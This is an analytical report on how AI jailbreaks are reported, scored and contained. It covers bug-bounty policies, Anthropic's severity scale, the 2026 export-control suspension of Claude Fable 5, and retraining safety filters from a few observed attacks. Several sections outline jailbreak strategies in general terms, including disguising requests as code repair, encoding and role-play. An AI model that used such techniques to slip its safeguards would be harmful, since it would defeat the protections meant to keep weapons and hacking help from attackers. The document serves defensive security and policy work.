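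Anthropic is much more open about other flaws. Under its software policy, it supports researchers' right to publish once they have agreed on the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It has also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for bug reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit to it without an NDA, publish after coordinating the timing, and tell other affected developers.

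Whether Google's AI bug bounty covers an attack depends mainly on who the attack harms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that jailbreaks and prompt injections are out of scope, and that Google tells people to report them with the buttons in its products. But SecurityWeek reports that the bounty accepts attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information, which a prompt injection can do. An older version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted such injections but excluded bad content that users generate in their own sessions. Longpre and colleagues found that Google allows public disclosure of accepted flaws.

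Meta limited its bug bounty to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, but provides an email address for reporting them. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company promises to "take every report seriously". In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used this address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. A report this serious warranted a reply, though one case doesn't show how SpaceXAI treats other reports.

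Researchers can also report attacks to 0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla that covers many companies' models. 0DIN pays only $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails, according to its *Program Scope*, while OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional software flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### The case that disclosure is broken

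Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They argue that many developers offer no official way to report jailbreaks, that most existing reporting channels require overly broad nondisclosure agreements, and that developers themselves grade the reports, using rules that researchers cannot see. As a result, some researchers publish working jailbreaks on social media, and others may not report them at all.

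They also think developers have reasons to play down the reports they receive. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a written record of a danger could later help someone sue for negligence. The second explanation is more speculative, because a developer that ignores reports may be worried about lawsuits or may have too few staff to handle them.

Anthropic's terms support much of the complaint. The company awards bounties at its "sole criteria and discretion" using an internal rubric, and its NDA sets no time limit on keeping jailbreaks secret after they are fixed. Its software policy promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but this safe harbor does not clearly protect people who jailbreak models, because the policy excludes adversarial testing.

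Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal biological jailbreaks, and its software policy gives an email address for jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to safely report jailbreaks for biological and other weapons. Researchers may still struggle to get a reply, and Gleave reports that even FAR.AI, with its personal contacts, gets no guarantee that a developer will act.

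They want developers to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, and to share jailbreaks that affect other companies. Developers would also publish their grading rules and keep their programmes open all year. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, judge severity by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once and pay researchers from a developer-financed fund.

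### The developers' side

Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a disclosure programme is therefore the wrong tool. OpenAI similarly excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty on Bugcrowd because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples of it.

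Developers can often block a particular jailbreak quickly, as OpenAI did before launching GPT-5.6, but AISI's continued success suggests that the underlying weakness lasts much longer. That weakness is a good reason to keep researching, but reports are still worth accepting because even an incomplete fix makes known attacks harder to use, and the developer learns what to look for in its logs. OpenAI now pays $50,000 for biological jailbreaks, so it evidently sees some value in reports about the most severe ones.

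Developers also have good reason to keep working attacks secret. Criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and its techniques may remain useful afterwards. For example, many of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI built from public techniques still worked on Grok 4.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recognise this danger and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. The disagreement is about whether the public may learn that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to fix it. Publishing those facts would help attackers much less than publishing the prompts, and customers could use the facts to judge a supplier.

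Accepting a wider range of reports would also bring in more bad ones. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that large technology companies are receiving large numbers of poorly researched, AI-generated bug reports. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which assigns standard identifiers to software flaws, described growing workloads at every stage from triage to repair. Anthropic (2026) required a working demonstration in its software disclosure programme and reserved the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. Requiring evidence seems better than excluding a whole class of flaws, though somebody still has to check the evidence.

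### Sharing reports between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, has an agreement for member firms to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum announced the agreement in March 2025 and published a progress update in February 2026, according to its *Publications* page. This could solve part of the notification problem, but it is unclear how many jailbreaks the members share or how quickly they act on them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for public information on how much members use the channel.

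MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack methods against AI systems, also accepts reports about any company's system. Its form has 53 fields, 15 of them required, while OpenAI's form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven. The extra detail helps recipients but probably discourages people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about MITRE and similar coordinating bodies, which suggests that researchers seldom report to these bodies.

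Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce the work of reporting AI flaws and released it on 1 July 2026. The reporter first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI does not accept such material and directs reporters to the proper authorities. For other flaws, it shows only the relevant fields, six of them compulsory, and produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the report or choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, since a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

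One recipient of FLARE-AI reports is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. According to the university, the reports can enter VINCE, the center's system for handling them. Experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE identifier and a public notice. This coordination could particularly help a business that runs an AI product on someone else's model, because a researcher who reports only to the model's developer may not know the business exists.

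FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at launch and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its designers had security researchers test early versions of the form on real flaws and improved it in response, but they left its effect on reporting rates and triage speed to future research. For now, anyone with an urgent jailbreak to report should also contact each affected developer directly.

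## Judging severity and containing an attack before a fix exists

A developer can rarely fix a new attack on the day it learns of it. Until a fix is ready, the developer has to judge how dangerous the attack is and decide how much of the service to restrict, often based on a report that gives little detail. Underrating the attack lets people keep using it, while overrating it may leave harmless users without a useful system for weeks. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about such a judgment in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 was offline for two and a half weeks as a result.

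### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

For nearly two decades, security teams have graded ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Developers and governments had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. In early July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected cyber defenders access to Anthropic's strongest hacking models.

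The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
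| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

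Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can reproduce may still yield attacks that an expert hacker could not write unaided. Poor output lowers the capability gain. If most of the vulnerabilities in the model's output are not real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones.

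The assessor adds the four scores to get the initial level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless example of SQL injection from common tutorials is CJS-0.

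Adding the scores is simple but loses information. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for discoverability adds as much to the total on those two measures as one that scores 2 on each. The first jailbreak is powerful but secret, and its score could rise quickly if somebody leaked it. An operator should keep the four separate scores alongside the total, and score the jailbreak again when the facts change.

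Assessors may raise the initial level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, all of them dangers that the sum of four scores can understate. A narrow, unreliable jailbreak might still reveal a critical new flaw in widely used software. The weakness might be so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time, or attackers might be able to combine the jailbreak with another one.

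The ban on lowering the level also makes sense, because a developer selling a popular product will be tempted to find reasons why an inconvenient score is too high. But the ban offers only partial protection, since the same developer can still be lenient when scoring the axes, and a score of zero for capability gain is enough to decide the result.

### Severity depends on what other tools can do

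Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model then and gotten it to find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large, assuming no other tool or model could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would have a capability gain of zero and a level of CJS-0.

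To score a jailbreak properly, an assessor has to read the model's answer and also try the same task with other models and ordinary security tools. The assessor must record the date too, because those tools keep improving.

A weakness of this approach is that if five companies' models all help with the same attack, each company can give its own jailbreak a low score because the other four models are available. Attackers would have plenty of help, but no company would have rated its jailbreak as severe. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, which is the right basis for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but somebody also needs to track the total danger from all of them.

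Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### The CNAS axes, and who should do the grading

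The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed four axes of its own a few days before Anthropic published its draft. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) covers all kinds of jailbreaks, including those for chemical and biological weapons.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth of capability gain |
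| Depth | Whether it works for one message, a longer conversation or long tasks by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

The most useful addition to the CJS scale is depth, meaning how far into a task a jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak that fails after one message helps somebody planning a cyberattack much less than one that holds throughout a long task. Depth can also change quickly. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 reported that AISI developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. The CJS scale could partly reflect depth through breadth or ease of weaponization, but a separate axis would make it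 harder to overlook.

CNAS wants the government to match its response to the assessed risk, though it does not combine its axes into a single number. The options range from a patch, through broader repairs and identity checks, to cutting off public access. The government could also strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target, which helps regardless of which model they use.

The two proposals differ most over who should grade jailbreaks. The draft CJS scale lets developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that a framework owned by the companies under evaluation will lack credibility, much as it would if software vendors scored their own flaws. It would prefer a neutral body to run the framework, such as OWASP (a nonprofit that publishes security guidance), the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure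 AI. The writer has a stake in the answer, having helped to found OWASP's scoring project for AI flaws, but the objection is a good one. Anthropic, for example, drafted a scale on which the recent jailbreak of its own Fable 5 would score very low.

CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. These agencies have relevant expertise and don't sell AI models, but the government isn't always impartial either. After the order against Fable 5, Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic and asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order, according to CyberScoop.

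In the first few hours, the developer has to make an initial judgment of severity itself, because it controls the system and usually has the logs. An outside body could then repeat the scoring from the same evidence. This would not prevent an early mistake, but it would give both sides a firmer basis for argument than competing descriptions of a report the public hasn't seen.

Resilient Cyber also objects that a jailbreak score leaves out where the model is running. The same technique does far more damage against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. CVSS has this problem too, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines. A business that receives a jailbreak score from its supplier should therefore check what its own version of the model can read and do, and may need to treat a "medium"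 jailbreak as an emergency.

### Ways to contain an attack

A severity score only helps if the operator has something to do with it. These are the main ways to limit the harm before a proper fix is ready:

| Measure | What it does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary filter | Blocks requests or answers that resemble the attack | Blocks some harmless requests, and attackers may find a way around it |
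| Rate limit | Caps how often each account can try | Slows down heavy users, and attackers can open more accounts |
| Removing a tool | Takes away the action that the attack misuses | Everyone loses the feature |
| Routing to a weaker model | Sends suspicious requests to a less capable model | Gives some legitimate users worse answers |
| Identity checks | Restrict a risky capability to approved people | Take time, collect personal data and exclude people who can't qualify |
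| Rollback | Restores an earlier version of the model or its safeguards | Loses improvements and may reopen old weaknesses |
| Suspension | Switches the system off | Everyone loses the whole service |

The choice of containment measure depends on how the attack does harm. Removing a tool works well against an attack that needs the tool, but when a chatbot's answer is itself the harm, the operator needs a filter, a weaker model or tighter access. Rate limits work best against attacks that need many attempts, but they do little against a jailbreak that works the first time.

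Rollback is attractive when an update caused the problem, such as when poisoned data has corrupted a spam filter, but it won't help if the previous version has the same weakness. Suspending a filter also has different consequences from suspending a chatbot, because switching off a malware filter lets every file through unless the operator holds the files back. It is usually safer to quarantine unfamiliar files and accept the delay.

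Anthropic designed Fable 5 from the start to route some requests to a weaker model. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and argued that an answer from Opus was much better than a refusal. That seems right for most users, though a security team that pays for the stronger model may disagree.

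A safeguard hidden from users can be narrower and quicker to build than a visible one, but a user who gets a poor answer can't tell that a filter caused it, and so can't report the mistake. Anthropic initially made some of Fable 5's other safeguards invisible because attackers can probe visible ones, and making those robust takes time. Within days it apologised and made them visible (Willison, 2026).

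Operators can use some of these measures only if they have prepared them in advance. Identity checks take more than a few hours to build, and rollback requires a working copy of the old version. Any temporary measure should have an owner and a review date, because an emergency filter that nobody reviews can keep blocking harmless requests long after the permanent fix is in place.

### How much a quick filter saves

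An invented example shows how much time matters. Attackers try a new jailbreak 200 times a day and succeed 40% of the time. The developer needs five days to put an effective defence in place, so the exposure window is five days and the number of successful attacks is

200 × 0.40 × 5 = 400

Now suppose that after one day the developer adds a crude filter, which cuts the success rate to 10% for the remaining four days. The total becomes

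(200 × 0.40 × 1) + (200 × 0.10 × 4) = 80 + 80 = 160

The filter doesn't speed up the permanent fix, but it prevents 240 successful attacks. Each day's delay in adding it would allow another 60. If the team spent a second day improving the filter so that only 5% of attempts succeeded, the total would be 160 + 30 = 190, which is worse than using the crude filter on time. The team would do better to release the crude filter first and improve it afterwards.

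The calculation assumes that attackers keep making 200 attempts a day. If they respond to the filter by trying four times as often, they get 800 × 0.10 = 80 successes a day, as many as before. A rate limit is therefore useful alongside a filter, even though neither is very effective alone. The number of daily successes also matters less when one is enough to cause a disaster, because a persistent attacker will probably get past a filter that stops only 90% of attempts.

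The filter also blocks some harmless requests. Suppose the service handles a million of them a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5%. Over four days it blocks 20,000 harmless requests to prevent 240 attacks, or about 83 for each attack. Suspending the service after the first day would prevent the other 80 attacks as well, but it would turn away four million harmless requests. That is almost 50,000 more refusals than with the filter for each additional attack prevented. Suspension could be worthwhile if a successful attack helps somebody build a weapon, but clearly not if the jailbreak only makes a chatbot swear.

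The attack may also have been in use for some time before anyone notices it. If the attackers in the example had been active for ten days before the developer found out, they would already have succeeded 800 times. An operator can discover this only by searching old logs. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required all customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks. It promised to log all human access to the data and, in almost all cases, to delete the data after 30 days. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy hurt its relationship with customers, some of whom had previously been able to keep their data out of its records.

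### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic warned at launch that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to be caught.

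Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to provide security findings it would normally withhold, broadly by presenting the task as ordinary code repair. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

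Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details.

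The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even one of its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

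Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 under the order. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Based on a letter that Reuters saw, DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks and address them.

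### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's best evidence is its test of weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduced the one exploit in Amazon's report. If those tests captured everything the technique could do, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

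Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to its strongest models, but the tests don't quite settle this. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Weaker models could find those flaws too, so the tests provide less evidence about what the technique would produce on harder code, where Fable 5's additional ability might matter. A comparison on difficult, previously unexamined code would have been a better test.

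The administration judged severity by what the model behind the safeguards could do. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. On this view, only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a dangerous hacking tool, so any way around them was alarming even if it had yielded little so far. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He also pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

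In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He said Amodei declined, and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed export controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official accused the company of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

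These accounts are less contradictory than they seem. Anthropic evidently did not agree to withdraw the model voluntarily, and it told officials that the jailbreak was simple and possible with other models. Officials could easily have taken this as a refusal. But if the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic probably could not have trained and tested a new classifier in time. It could perhaps have offered a temporary filter that sent much more coding work to Opus 4.8, though this would have made the service considerably worse for users. The public accounts do not show whether anyone proposed this, and it would not have satisfied the eventual order, which restricted who could use the models and did not mention a particular technique.

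The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since its users already had the cyber safeguards lifted. The government may have had wider worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which companies had access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, though Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

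Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the rules did not require them to. If the wider risks were decisive, the speed of the order is easier to understand, but the jailbreak was a poor public justification for it.

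The public evidence favors Anthropic's view of how severe this jailbreak was. The administration's complaint about Anthropic's response is harder to judge because it depends on private conversations that the two sides describe differently.

### What the new classifier cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5 in general, but the favourable assessment of the old safeguards makes the original suspension harder to justify.

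The 99% figure applies to one known technique and may not hold for other jailbreaks. The new classifier also flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic had already made the safety margin unusually wide. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was when it announced the classifier. For a service with a million harmless coding requests a day, a rise of one percentage point would send another 10,000 of them to the weaker model.

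Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback. She argues that the behaviour in the paper was not a jailbreak, because defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and test whether it works. Removing this ability would make the model worse at defence, while attackers could use other models that US export controls don't cover. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter in support of lifting the controls, although Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read the paper.

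After Fable 5 returned, she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defensive work now triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8, and that most organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos 5. She was wrong that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, if "fix" means block the reported technique. But Anthropic's account of the false positives supports her main point that blocking the technique would hurt defenders.

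Routing these requests to Opus 4.8 is also an odd remedy for this jailbreak, because Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. It makes sense only as protection against flaws that Fable 5 might find and Opus 4.8 can't. That matches the aim Anthropic has since described, which is to allow repairs of simple or already known flaws and block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. The distinction is sensible but hard for a classifier to apply, since a request to repair a file looks the same whether the flaw inside is trivial or one that only a top expert would notice. Checking the model's answer as well should help, because the flaw is visible there.

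The suspension may also affect whether companies share evidence of the next attack. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and give them its new safeguards to test. Other developers have made no such promise as part of this settlement, and they have now seen a competitor lose its best product within four days of launch.

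## Updating filters from a few observed attacks

Containment gives developers time for a proper fix, and for a chatbot the quickest one is usually to retrain its filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to use a single observed jailbreak to build a filter that blocks the whole family it belongs to. Attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of release, so the researchers studied how good a filter can become after someone has seen an attack work, rather than trying to build one that withstands every attack.

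### From one attack to a retrained filter

The filter in their experiments is a safeguard classifier that reads each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the main model. Updating it takes five steps:

1. Observe at least one successful jailbreak.
2. Give the jailbreak to a language model, which summarises the strategy and then writes new prompts that use it to ask for other harmful things.
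3. Mix these variants with an equal number of harmless prompts. The researchers took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of real queries to ChatGPT.
4. Retrain the filter on the mixture, which came to between 10,000 and 12,000 prompts.
5. Reset the filter's threshold so that the system refuses the same share of prompts as before.

Without the last step, the results would be hard to interpret, because any filter can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything.

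The second step sometimes produces variants that are not attacks. In one case, Peng and colleagues asked the model for a variant about making a bomb, and it wrote a request for a household device that warns neighbours of an emergency. A filter trained to treat that request as an attack may start blocking harmless questions, so the variants are worth checking before they are used.

The researchers built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well such updates work. It has six jailbreak strategies, which range from encoding a request to leading up to it over several messages. They used each strategy on 100 harmful requests to get examples for the update, and on 100 different requests to test the updated filter. They used a third set of 100 to test the filter against an altered version of the strategy, such as one with a different encoding. The filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, protected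 GPT-4o and two small open models in turn.

Retraining after seeing one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same attacks and 93.6% on the altered ones. These are relative reductions, so an attack that used to work half the time would now work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% of the time in its altered form.

### Five ways to update a filter

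Retraining (the researchers call it "guard fine-tuning") was the best of five methods. All five used the generated variants.

| Method | How it works | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks but not a list of harmless prompts | Cut success more than 15-fold on the same attacks after one example, but did much worse on altered ones |
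| Filter fine-tuning | The operator retrains the filter on attacks, variants and harmless prompts | Best on both the same and altered attacks, with very few extra refusals |
| Embedding classifier | Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model separates attacks from harmless prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
| Examples in context | The filter sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than text patterns did |
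| Defensive suffix | The system adds a reminder to the user's prompt before the main model reads it | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on the originals, but gained little from more variants |

Text patterns probably fail on altered attacks because they match wording, which is the easiest thing for an attacker to change.

Much of fine-tuning's success comes from the generated variants. When the researchers retrained the filter on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across the original and altered tests. When they instead made 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants mattered less. The attack success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, but it did not fall steadily as the generators got stronger.

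Before any variants existed, the defensive suffix did better than fine-tuning or text patterns, so it seems a reasonable stopgap for the first hours and for businesses that cannot retrain their supplier's filter. An operator with many models may not need to tune a separate prompt for each. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tuned prompt-based defences on a few models and reused them on others that gave similar answers. Defences tuned on three models were enough to cover a population of 82.

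*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a newer method related to the examples-in-context method. The system keeps searchable collections of known attacks and adds to them from public datasets and research papers, for instance weekly or monthly. With weekly updates, the system would add a newly published attack three or four days after publication, on average. These updates don't cover attacks that nobody has published.

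### Use in live systems

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a goal of strengthening the classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, depending on its severity.

Anthropic also tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from human red-teaming, which it split by date. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This is better evidence than the altered attacks in RapidResponseBench, because the later prompts came from people trying to break a real defence. But those people wrote the prompts before the updated classifier existed, so they could not adapt to it.

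Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. When deployment takes that long, faster training would hardly shorten the time the system remains exposed.

The most detailed account of a live system comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated a small commercial filter since April 2026. Its security team confirms each new threat and collects at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, and software checks them and keeps the most useful. Sangfor retrains the filter from its base model on all the data kept so far, so that it still detects earlier threats.

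An update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second round of training, and about two of those hours are human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the new system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, whereas the team had previously managed at most three or four a month. The one failure was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the attack variants are weak in such languages, so the filter was trained on poor examples.

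Sangfor's threats include more than jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues describe six in detail. Three are ways to disguise familiar harmful requests, and the other three are subjects that the filter had not been trained on, including gambling and misinformation about territorial sovereignty. An operator can use the same process to enforce any rule, and a fast update does not show that the rule is good.

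Little else has been published about live use. Anthropic's figures come from stored prompts and Sangfor's from test sets, though Sangfor drew most of its test prompts from customer traffic. Neither company reports how often attackers got through in the weeks before and after an update, which is the figure an operator would most like to see.

### Harmless requests that look like attacks

RapidResponseBench probably understates how often filters block harmless prompts. WildChat's compilers had already removed inappropriate content, so few of its prompts are borderline. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on WildChat, and that part of the good result may come from the model adapting to that dataset.

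Anthropic found a larger downside when it tested its updated classifier on a set of difficult biology questions, where the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably fix this.

Sangfor builds such examples into every update. For gambling, it pairs requests for help with gambling with requests for information that discourages it, so the filter can't do well by reacting to the topic alone. For a disguise such as role-play, Sangfor puts harmless requests into the same disguise.

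Before the role-play update, the filter caught 97.4% of role-play attacks, but only because it blocked most role-play prompts, including 66.9% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and blocked 1.7% of the harmless prompts. An operator who measured only missed attacks would have seen no reason to update the filter.

### Noticing the attack

Every version of this method starts with an observed attack, so the filter is not updated unless something recognises that an attack has happened. Peng and colleagues assume that offline review can recognise a jailbroken answer.

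Even when somebody does notice an attack, the delay before they notice it may matter more than the speed of the update. Suppose an attack circulates for ten days before anyone spots it, and a manual update takes three more. Cutting the update to 16 hours would shorten the exposure window by 18%, from 13 days to about 10.7. Noticing the attack five days sooner, with the same three-day update, would shorten it by 38%. Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours is measured from when its team begins to confirm a threat, so it excludes the time the attack went unnoticed.

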